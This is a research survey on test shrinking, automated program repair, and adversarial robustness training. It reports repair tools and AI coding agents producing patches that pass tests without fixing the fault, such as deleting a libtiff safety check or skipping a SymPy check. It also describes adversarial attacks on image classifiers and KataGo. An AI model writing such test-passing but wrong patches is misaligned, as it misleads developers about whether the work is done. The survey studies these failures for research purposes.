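Shrinking can also preserve the cause of a failure but remove evidence of its severity, as with the numerical error that Hypothesis reduced to 0.500001. Time limits led to the same problem. A test that broke a 200-millisecond limit would shrink to one that took 201 milliseconds, which might take 199 on the next run and pass. Hypothesis now raises the limit during shrinking to halfway between the real limit and the slowest time seen. If the slowest run took 1,000 milliseconds, the shrunken test must take more than 600. The shrunken test is larger as a result, but it fails more reliably and better shows how slow the program can be.

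### From one failure to a class of failures

Some tools try to find other inputs that fail for the same reason. *smartcheck redux* (2014) lists this kind of generalisation as a feature that SmartCheck, another Haskell testing tool, has and QuickCheck lacks. The basic idea is to keep most of the shrunken input fixed, replace one part with different random values, and run the test each time. If every replacement fails, the tool reports that this part can be anything. This helps show whether the part's value matters, which deleting it can't do because deletion shows only that the failure can occur without that part.

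Suppose a function for adding entries to a search tree wrongly keeps the old value when the key is already there. The shrunken failure is a tree with one entry, key −25 and value 0, to which the test adds key −25 with value 1. Keys and values can be any whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. Replacing one part at a time can then produce two kinds of mistake:

- If the tool replaces the old value, 2,000 of the 2,001 possibilities still fail. The exception is 1, because the old and new values are then the same. A hundred random tries miss this exception about 95% of the time, so the tool would probably report that the old value can be anything, which is slightly too broad.
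- If the tool replaces the stored key, the test passes for every key except −25. The tool would report that the key must be −25, which is far too narrow, since any key causes the failure as long as the stored and added keys match.

Nearly every input that fits the resulting description fails, but the description covers only one of the 2,001 keys that can cause the failure. To find the real rule, the tool has to change both keys together, so it must already be able to express "the same key twice". Winston's arch program similarly needed the concept of a prism.

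More random tries make an overly broad description less likely but can't rule it out. If one replacement in a hundred passes, a hundred random tries will find no passing replacement 37% of the time.

With a good description of the class, a tool could give a repairer many varied tests instead of a single small one. A table entry for 37 would fail most tests drawn from "37 and above". But tests drawn from "key −25 with any old value" all use the same key, so a patch that handled only −25 would pass them.

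### Whether people debug better with smaller tests

Much of the case for shrinking is that it saves developers time, but researchers usually measure the size of the result and how long the shrinker takes. Keles and colleagues call debugging time the ultimate measure of a shrinker but leave a user study to future work. MacIver and Donaldson say the effect on debugging is hard to quantify. They add that developers benefit when they can predict what a shrinker can remove, because they can then infer that whatever remains is important.

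Chen and colleagues cite some evidence that people debug more easily from short random tests than from human-written ones. That comparison changes where the test came from, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shrinking. A direct experiment would give developers the same fault with either the original test or its shrunken version, then check their repairs on related failures that neither group had seen.

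## Program repair experiments with failing tests

Yang and colleagues have run roughly this experiment on language models. They gave models the same faulty programs with either the original failing test or a shrunken version of it, and checked the repairs on other tests. Their results are easier to interpret if we know how often a repair that passes its tests is still wrong. Researchers first measured this on an older kind of repair tool.

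### Generate and validate

A *generate-and-validate* tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It generates many altered versions of the program, runs the tests on each, and accepts a version that passes them all. GenProg, a prominent tool of this kind, works as follows:

1. It looks for statements that the program executes during the failing tests, and treats these as likely places for the fault.
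2. It creates random patches that delete such statements or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It scores each patch by the tests it passes, with some tests counting more than others.
4. It combines and alters patches, favouring those with high scores, until one passes every test or time runs out.
5. It removes any parts of the successful patch that the program can do without and still pass.

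The result is a plausible patch, but the tests are the tool's only information about the program's purpose. For the program that fails from 37 upwards, one extra table entry would end the search. The failing tests specify what has to change, and only the passing tests stop the tool from breaking something else.

### Passing one set of tests and failing another

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured how often such patches fail on tests the repair tool did not have. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment, and a test generator produced most of the other to cover every branch of a correct solution.

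GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, tried to repair the 778 versions that failed some of the instructor's tests and passed others. GenProg found a plausible patch for 59.9% of them and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. For both tools, the median patch passed only 75.0% of the held-back generated tests. When a program passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were as likely to break held-back tests as to fix them. The students' own repairs also failed held-back tests, and did not differ significantly from the tools' repairs.

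One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's version gave no answer if the first number was the largest and the second the smallest, as in (8, 2, 6). Smith and colleagues ran GenProg on this program with the generated tests, of which only (2, 0, 1) failed. Different random seeds produced different patches. A harmful one made the program return the third number in almost every case where the second is smaller than the first. A correct one made it return the third number whenever no other rule applied. The median is 6 for every input below:

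| Input | Student's program | Harmful patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 8, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 6, 8, 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 2, 6 | no answer | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Both patches pass all the generated tests and fix every input that showed the original fault. But the harmful patch breaks two other orderings, which the generated tests didn't include, so the program now handles four of the six orderings instead of five.

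(Smith and colleagues say that the correct patch leaves the student's "incorrect equality checks" in place. Those checks return a number that appears twice. They are right, because a number that appears twice among three is always the median, so the patch is correct for every input.)

The failing test in this example, (2, 0, 1), is also the smallest possible. The fault requires three different numbers in a certain order, so no failing input made of non-negative whole numbers has a smaller number in any position. The harmful patch fixes both this input and the larger (8, 2, 6), but passing tests such as (6, 2, 8) would have ruled it out. Whether the tool could accept a harmful patch therefore depended here on the choice of passing tests, not on the size of the failing test.

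The wider results also suggest that good tests matter. When the tools had more of the instructor's tests to work from, their patches passed more of the held-back tests. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two sets, so that the tools worked from the generated tests, the patches did much worse on the instructor's tests. The swap also changed the tests used for scoring, so part of that gap may be because the instructor's tests were harder to pass.

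### Deleting the feature that fails

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined patches for large C programs, including PHP and the compression tool gzip. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects. Of the 414 GenProg patches, 304 were implausible, meaning that they gave wrong output on at least one test they were supposed to pass. Some test scripts had ignored the program's output and checked only whether it reported a normal exit.

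The table counts defects. RSRepair is another name for TrpAutoRepair, and its developers tried only 24 of the 105:

| Tool | Reported as fixed | At least one plausible patch | At least one correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or making the program stop or return early. In libtiff, an image library, a safety check sometimes rejected valid input, which made a test fail. No test contained input that the check should reject, so the tools removed the check. That reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run their own code.

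Qi and colleagues built Kali to see how much a repair tool could achieve just by removing functionality. It can delete code, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. It correctly patched as many defects as the best of the more elaborate tools.

The researchers then wrote new tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran it again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests against those as well, GenProg found no patches. This process resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, and it shows the same dependence on what the learner can propose. A later tool called SPR could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only three of those patches. It had the same limitation as the learner that could only add table entries.

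Most of the defects also had only one failing test. The unpatched program already passed every other test, so a plausible patch scored just one test higher, and the scores did little to guide the search toward it. More failing tests might have helped, but *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) suggests that they are not enough. In experiments on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java programs, automatically generated tests changed the patches that tools produced but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

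### Shrinking the test before the repair

A language model can write code that appears nowhere in the faulty program, so it can propose a wider range of repairs. Yang and colleagues tested whether such a model repairs more programs when their system, ReduceFix, includes a shrunken failing test in the repair prompt.

The experiments used 200 faulty C++ programs submitted to the contest site AtCoder, ten for each of 20 problems. The contests took place after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Every program had failed on a large official test. The median test file was over 1 megabyte, and the largest was over 8 megabytes.

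Each prompt contained the problem description and the faulty program, along with either no test, the original failing test or the shrunken one. A model had ten attempts at each program and succeeded if any of them passed all the official tests:

| Model | No test | Original test | Shrunken test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 8.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20.0% | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
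| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Every model scored best with the shrunken test, but the gains were small for the stronger models. With the shrunken test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B repaired 11 more of the 200 programs than it did with no test, Qwen-Plus four more, GLM-4-9B three more and DeepSeek-V3 one more. On the first attempt alone, DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better with the original test (46.1%) than with the shrunken one (45.9%).

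The largest relative gain Yang and colleagues report, 53.8%, is GLM-4-9B's rise from 6.5% to 10.0%, or seven more programs repaired. This model did worse with the original test than with no test, so more than half of its gain came from removing text that had been hurting its performance.

The benefit also depended on the problem's difficulty. Nine of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's 11 extra repairs were for problems of medium difficulty. On the easiest problems, GLM-4-9B and Qwen-Plus both did best with no test. Yang and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over the original test, but the 200 programs came from only 20 problems, ten for each, so the results are less independent than results from 200 separate bugs would be.

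Shrunken tests also helped in ChatRepair, a system that shows the model how its repair failed and lets it try again. They raised the success rate within ten attempts from 30.5% to 37.0%.

These results all come from prompting, so they can't show whether training on shrunken tests would make a model better at repairing other programs.

The set-up also provides help that a developer may not have. The shrinker has to compare the faulty program with a correct one, which contest organisers have but someone repairing new software usually doesn't. The official tests then pick out the successful repair from the ten attempts. With weaker tests, a developer could easily accept a plausible but wrong repair.

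### A shorter prompt or an isolated cause

The shrunken test is both shorter than the original and closer to the cause of the failure. To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues tried two more prompts on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One listed up to ten lines of wrong output next to the expected ones, without the input. The other included both the shrunken test and the original:

| Added to the prompt | Average prompt length | Success within ten attempts |
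|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1 KB | 20.0% |
| Mismatched output lines | 3.1 KB | 20.0% |
| Shrunken test | 6.4 KB | 25.5% |
| Original test | 30.6 KB | 19.0% |
| Shrunken and original tests | 36.4 KB | 19.0% |

Adding the original test to the prompt with the shrunken test eliminated the gain, even though the prompt still contained the same isolated case. Much of the benefit therefore depended on keeping the prompt short. But the prompt with the mismatched output lines was even shorter and didn't help, so this model needed a complete failing case with little other text around it.

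That still doesn't show that shrinking helped by isolating the cause. A short failing input that nobody had shrunk, such as a small random one, might have worked just as well, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

The original test was also at a disadvantage that the table doesn't show, because the model usually received only the two ends of the file. ReduceFix cuts a test that is too long for the prompt down to its first and last lines. Prompts with the original test averaged 30.6 kilobytes, although at least half of the test files were around 1 megabyte or more. In many cases, the prompt may therefore have left out the details that caused the failure, whereas Yang and colleagues suggest that they were lost in the middle of it. The same probably happened with the huge failing test in their example with two sorted lists.

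Yang and colleagues tested these prompts only on the model that had gained the most from shrunken tests. DeepSeek-V3 did almost no better with a shrunken test than with no test, and today's coding models are much stronger than any of the four models in the study. The result is best read as evidence about weaker models with limited ability to use long prompts.

### Choosing the shortest failing input

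The comparison of short and long failing inputs by He and colleagues comes closer to testing length alone. The shortest input had a clear advantage on easy contest problems, but the gap was smaller on other tasks. These figures are averages over three models:

| Tasks | Correct without feedback | Gain with shortest | Gain with median | Gain with longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, medium | 36.4% | +6.0 | +5.6 | +5.2 |
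| Contest problems, hard | 10.5% | +4.0 | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | 85.8% | +7.0 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
| SWE-bench, faults in real software | 16.6% | +3.7 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

The shortest of the three inputs always did best, but it beat the longest by less than 2 points, and the longest gave at least half as much gain. Having a failing case therefore mattered more than having the shortest one. How size was measured mattered even less. On HumanEval, the input that executed the fewest lines of code gave a gain of 7.1 points, slightly more than the shortest input.

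He and colleagues report a larger effect in a separate experiment on contest problems with one model, DeepSeek-R1-32B. They say that replacing a random failing input with the shortest one raised the share of correct programs from 64.4% to 67.2%. But they also give 64.4% as this model's score with no feedback. If the starting figure comes from the model without feedback, the 2.8-point gain combines the effect of receiving a failing input with the effect of choosing the shortest one.

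The rest of that experiment tested feedback about general properties. A second model writes five rules that any correct output should satisfy, such as that the prime factors of a number must multiply to that number. The system discards rules that contradict the examples in the problem description and runs the program on 64 generated inputs. It then shows the first model the shortest input that breaks a rule, together with the rule.

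Adding these rules to the shortest input raised the score from 67.2% to 68.5%. Discarding the faulty rules raised it to 71.6%, and allowing several rounds of repair raised it to 76.5%. Reliable rules added 4.4 points, more than the disputed 2.8 points for the shortest input. The rules help because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. On 100 contest problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote a valid check for 87 but a correct solution for only 63.

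A rule also makes it harder for a model to pass with a narrow patch. A program that special-cases one number would pass the test for that number, but the factoring rule applies to every input the system tries. Any of those inputs can be a failing test, and nobody has to work out the correct answer in advance.

### Coding agents with wrong patches

Language models now often work as coding agents, which read a whole software project, edit its files and run its tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined plausible patches that three such agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python projects.

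The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' tests, an average of 7.8% of the agents' plausible patches failed.

They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the developers' patch and fail with the agent's, or the other way round. The model succeeded for 29.6% of the plausible patches. A difference in behaviour is not always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be correct, and could not decide on the other 51. They estimate that 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong.

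One of the wrong patches closely resembles the deletions that Qi and colleagues found ten years earlier. SymPy, a mathematics library, failed to create an ordinary point when automatic evaluation was off, because it misclassified the coordinates as imaginary. The developers corrected how the library recognises imaginary numbers, whereas the agent made it skip the check whenever evaluation was off. The agent's patch removed the reported failure but also let the library accept points that had imaginary coordinates.

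Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke something that had worked before. Only six were partial fixes that left some of the reported fault in place, so narrow patches were a minority of the mistakes. In the full sample of 77, the difference in behaviour came from something extra in the agent's patch in 27.3% of cases and from a missing change in 5.2%.

Wang and colleagues studied older agents, but the 2026 tests by Yao and colleagues, described earlier, show that newer agents still have the problem.

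### Rewarding a model for passing tests

Developers can train a model on failing tests through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn when the reward depends only on passing tests. They used 5,274 programs, each with a fault planted in one line. The model wrote several repairs for each program, and training favoured those that scored better than the others.

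They tested the trained models on faulty versions of 1,205 new programs. They also asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, where the right response is to change nothing. The table compares this training with two alternatives, one that also penalises long edits and Zhan and colleagues' own method, which also rewards edits that are needed for the repair:

| Model and reward | Repairs that pass | Edited lines that were needed | Average lines edited | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
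|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Tests and short edits | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% | 18.8% |
| Tests and needed edits | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| Tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
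| Tests and short edits | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 | 47.0% | 13.5% |
| Tests and needed edits | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |

Rewarding the models only for passing tests made both much better at repair. It also made them more likely to rewrite correct programs, apparently because every program in training had a fault. But they broke fewer correct programs than before, which means many of the unnecessary rewrites were harmless.

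Zhan and colleagues conclude that this reward teaches models to edit more. The 4B model's average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines during training. On the new programs, however, both models edited slightly fewer lines after training than before, and a smaller share of those lines was needed. The evidence for unnecessary changes is therefore stronger than the evidence for longer ones.

This experiment counts a repair as successful if it passes the program's unit tests. A narrow patch that passes them counts the same as a robust fix, so the results don't show how many of the passing repairs were narrow. The reward also depends only on whether tests pass. The researchers didn't compare training on small failing inputs with training on large ones.

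### The smallest patch

The smallest patch is the smallest change to a program that makes its tests pass. A developer can use the smallest witness without wanting the smallest patch. For the program that fails from 37 upwards, the smallest patch is probably one table entry. The calculation is a larger change but a better repair.

A shrinker can reduce a patch much as it reduces a failing test, except that it keeps a deletion if the program still passes its tests. The result therefore depends heavily on the tests. Suppose a developer adds correct entries for 37 to 50, and the only test uses 37. Shrinking the patch would remove the entries for 38 to 50, because no test uses them.

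GenProg's last step shrinks its patches using ddmin's general approach. Smith and colleagues compared the patches before and after shrinking and found no significant difference in how many held-back tests they passed. Researchers had expected shrinking to help, because a small change seems to leave less room for code that handles only the tested inputs. Qi and colleagues' results also count against treating small size as a sign of quality. Nearly all of GenProg's 110 plausible patches amounted to a single deletion, and only five of the 110 were correct.

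Among language models' repairs, shorter edits were only slightly more likely to pass tests. Zhan and colleagues found that, before training, the correlation between short edits and passing tests was 0.13 for a 4B model and 0.14 for a 9B model. Compared with rewarding passing tests alone, adding a penalty for long edits lowered the pass rate by 1.8 percentage points for the 4B model and 4.6 for the 9B model, but raised it by 1 point for a 27B model. Training a second model to shorten finished patches lowered the pass rates of the two smaller models more, to 38.1% and 47.6%.

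Zhan and colleagues' own reward depends on whether each edit is useful. They start with a known correct repair, replace one part of it with the model's edit for the same fault, and run the tests. If the program passes, they find the smallest part of the model's edit that still repairs the fault and count any extra lines beyond a small allowance as unnecessary. The model therefore can't earn this part of the reward with a short edit that repairs nothing.

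This method kept pass rates about the same as training on tests alone and cut edits to around three lines. It requires a correct repair for every training program, and a short edit was always enough because all the planted faults were one line long. On faults spanning several lines or a whole project, the trained models' edits were still 63% to 71% shorter, and the share of needed lines rose by 17 to 20 percentage points. The models also solved more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

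Short patches are easier to review, even when they are no more likely to be correct, because a reviewer has to read every changed line. The strongest models still change more than they need to. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed the tests on 86.1% of the new programs, but only 61.5% of the lines it edited were necessary.

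## Tests on failures unlike those used in training

In program repair, the held-back tests usually check the same function on the same kind of input as the tests the repairer had. A harder test is to train a system on one kind of failure and then measure how it handles another. For example, researchers might train an image classifier on pictures with faint changes to every pixel and then test it on rotated pictures.

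In two earlier results, models trained on one kind of failure did poorly on another. Image classifiers that learned to resist one full-size step failed on shorter steps, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. A text classifier trained on insertions got worse at negations.

Most of the studies below did not train on the smallest failures. They test whether training on specific failures helps with other failures, but they don't isolate the effect of size. A poor result doesn't always mean the system learned too narrow a fix, because the two kinds of failure may have different causes.

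### Another measure of distance

An input's nearest failure depends on how distance is measured. The linear classifier from earlier answers "yes" at (3, 4) because 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5 is positive there. The table shows its nearest failure by three measures, and how the margin changes if training replaces the score with 5*x*₁ + 5:

| Measure | Nearest failure | Margin | Margin with the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
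| Largest change to either number | (0.14, 1.14) | 2.86 | 4 |
| Straight-line distance | (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the changes | (3, −1) | 5 | 4 |

The new classifier is more robust by the first measure, equally robust by the second and less robust by the third. A learner trained only on failures of the first kind has no evidence of the drop in robustness by the third measure.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of perturbation. One could change every pixel value by up to 4. The other could change values by any amount, as long as the changes added up to no more than 2,000. Each kind allows changes that the other doesn't. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 4 adds up to 12,288, which is over the second kind's limit, but the second kind can change seven values all the way from 0 to 255.

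| Training | Clean accuracy | Largest change | Sum of changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Largest change | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Sum of changes | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training on the largest change carried over poorly to the sum of changes, but training on the sum carried over fairly well to the largest change. Training on both gave 61.1% against both, not far below the 66.2% possible if one classifier could match each specialist. The two kinds of robustness are therefore largely compatible on these photographs, and the classifier trained only on the largest change seems to be weak mainly because it never trained on the other kind of failure.

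A classifier trained on two kinds of failure can still do worse when they are combined. Tramèr and Boneh trained another classifier on pixel changes and on small rotations and shifts. It got 65.7% of images right when the attack used whichever of the two was worse, but only 56.0% when the attack could combine a smaller rotation or shift with smaller pixel changes.

In a classifier of handwritten digits, the narrow repair was visible in the network's weights. The classifier was trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network's first layer learned to respond strongly only to values above 0.3. The training changes could not raise a black pixel above that value, and the classifier got 91.1% of digits right against them. Attacks limited by the other two measures of size can change fewer pixels by more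 than 0.3, and against those attacks accuracy fell to about 12%.

The threshold also kept PGD from finding this weakness, because small changes to a black pixel had almost no effect on the loss and so gave PGD no useful slope to follow. When Tramèr and Boneh limited the straight-line distance, PGD left the classifier with 78.1% accuracy, while an attack that uses no slopes cut it to 14.0%. Training on all three measures at once did not solve the problem. The best classifier trained this way got only 52.4% right against all three, although each classifier trained on a single measure had reached at least 71.8% on that measure.

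*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes another way to train on several measures, suggests that Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies might fall if they restarted their attacks from several random points. But Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 40 on the digits for their main attacks, which largely answers the objection.

### When no classifier can resist both

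Tramèr and Boneh also prove that two kinds of robustness can be incompatible. In their artificial task, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features each lean slightly towards it. A small change to every weak feature reverses their lean, while a larger change to the strong feature alone reverses that one. The proof compares two altered inputs:

1. Start with an input labelled +1 and reverse the weak features. The strong feature still points to +1, but the weak ones now lean towards −1.
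2. Start with an input labelled −1 and reverse the strong feature. It now points to +1, and the weak features lean towards −1.
3. The two kinds of altered input look the same but need opposite answers, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

A classifier's accuracies on the two perturbations therefore add up to 100%, so their average is no better than guessing. In this task, a classifier needs the strong feature to be robust to one perturbation and the weak features to be robust to the other. Failing on the second perturbation therefore doesn't show that the classifier missed the lesson of the first.

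### Adding new kinds of failure one at a time

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied classifiers whose developers learn about new attacks over time. They first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on perturbations limited by straight-line distance. They then trained it briefly on one new kind at a time, including recolouring and spatial distortion, which shifts parts of the image slightly:

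| Latest training | Straight-line | Distortion | Largest change | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Distortion | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| Largest change | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Recolouring | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

Each round improved accuracy on the newest attack, but later rounds reversed much of that gain. Accuracy under distortion rose from 2.1% to 54.5% and then fell to 3.9%. After all four rounds, the classifier labeled only 2.5% of images correctly under every attack.

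Keeping the old failures in the training data largely prevented this. When each round used the worst of all the attacks known so far, the final figure was 36.0%. Old failures therefore need to stay in a neural network's training data, much as programmers keep regression tests.

Dai and colleagues also tried to prepare the classifier for attacks it had not seen by adding a penalty for how far a perturbation moves the network's output scores. A classifier trained only on straight-line perturbations had 48.2% accuracy under distortion with the penalty and 2.1% without it. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points, but training took about twice as long.

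The justification for the penalty is a theorem that bounds the difference in average loss between two attacks. The bound is a constant times the sum of how far each attack moves the scores, plus a small sampling error. Training on one attack directly reduces only that attack's part of the sum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any protection against distortion. The evidence for that protection comes from the experiment.

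The protection also has limits. Dai and colleagues tested 12 kinds of attack on classifiers trained on one kind. Without a penalty, the better of two classifiers resisted all 12 on 1.3% of images. The best penalty in this comparison, which used random noise, raised that to 8.4%. It also lowered accuracy on the kind of attack used in training from 51.0% to 40.6%.

Other recent methods have made progress on narrower versions of the problem. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, and reports a 2.7% improvement against attacks that limit the sum of the changes. *Elytra* (2025) instead trained a small add-on for each attack. Each add-on can protect a model against the attack it was trained for, but a deployed model may face many attacks.

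### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training labels each altered image with the original answer, which teaches the right lesson only if the image still shows the same thing. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes the opposite failure, in which a change to the image alters the correct answer but not the network's answer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether adversarial training makes this failure more common. To alter a handwritten digit, they searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to change the original within a fixed limit. One researcher also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then identified the digits in the altered images.

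When each pixel could change by at most 0.4, people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the handmade ones. The researchers showed these images to a classifier that was mathematically proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of ordinary test digits under any change within that limit. It gave the original label for 96% of the automatic images, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was valid, but it treated the original label as correct even when the changes had turned a 3 into a 5.

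Training seems to have caused much of this. When changes of up to 0.3 led people to read a digit differently, an ordinary classifier's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while those of a classifier trained on perturbations of up to 0.3 never did. Few changes of this size altered people's answers, so the samples are small. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers and found that labels matched people's less often when the classifiers were trained with larger perturbation limits.

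The unwanted lesson also extended further beyond the range of changes used in training than the intended one did. A classifier trained on changes of up to 0.3 had very little resistance to changes of 0.4. But one trained on changes of up to 0.2 did worse than an ordinary classifier on digits that had been altered by 0.3 or more in ways that changed the correct answer.

Ordinary test images don't reveal the problem because the digits in this collection are uniform. An image with many bright pixels is fairly likely to show an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 may leave the number of bright pixels the same. A classifier can therefore do well by counting them, though the count has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training images, the classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an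 ordinary classifier.

A smaller change is less likely to alter the correct answer, which is a reason to train on smaller failures. Ding and colleagues' cap on the margin limits this risk in a similar way. But even classifiers trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one on digits that had changed class, so small limits don't remove the risk.

No simple measure of distance would solve the problem either. To solve it, a measure would always have to place images with the same answer closer together than images with different answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, since anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled example.

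### Training on both kinds of change

The obvious reply is to train on changes that should alter the answer as well as changes that should not. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, did this with 500 automatically altered digits that ten people had relabelled. They tested the classifiers on 100 ordinary perturbations and on Tramèr and colleagues' 100 handmade digits:

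| Training | Clean accuracy | Answer should stay the same | People's new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Perturbations | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Perturbations, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds at once raised accuracy on the handmade digits by 13 points compared with training on perturbations alone, but lowered accuracy on ordinary perturbations by 10 points. This is a reasonable compromise, though accuracy on the handmade digits was still lower than after ordinary training. Training on one kind and then the other undid much of the protection gained from the first, as Dai and colleagues also found.

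Training on failures can also teach the wrong lesson if nobody checks their labels. When Rauter and colleagues used the program's labels for the altered digits instead of people's, the score of the classifier already trained on perturbations fell to 17.4% on perturbations and 28.0% on the handmade digits.

Digits altered so that their class changes play the same role as minimal edits to text. These digits and ordinary perturbations can't replace each other, and making the changes smaller doesn't make up for leaving out either kind.

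### Go programs and new attacks

With images, it is often unclear whether two kinds of failure have the same cause. Failures of Go programs are easier to compare because human players can recognise the common pattern.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, and can then capture the ring because KataGo misjudges how vulnerable it is. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned to win this way without a computer's help. The attacking program loses to amateurs.

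Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the program's training. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and at first 0.08% of its games started from such positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo.
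- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to check whether the original network's design had caused the weakness.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. After training on the added positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. In the nine-round experiment, it learned to beat each latest attacker in more than 95% of games, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the defended programs. Go programs usually play better when they search more before each move, so the table also gives the number of search steps:

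| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
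| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This is a different fault, so there was little reason to expect training on rings to fix it.

All the other new attacks still used rings. They varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it, but humans found the variants about equally easy to defend against. The defences were therefore narrow patches that left other failures with the same cause.

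The failures from nine rounds of training were not varied enough to teach KataGo the general rule that rings are vulnerable. Each attacker in the series started from the previous one, which may have kept the attacks similar. KataGo also had to learn the rule from wins and losses alone, whereas a novice who is told it can defend against all the variants.

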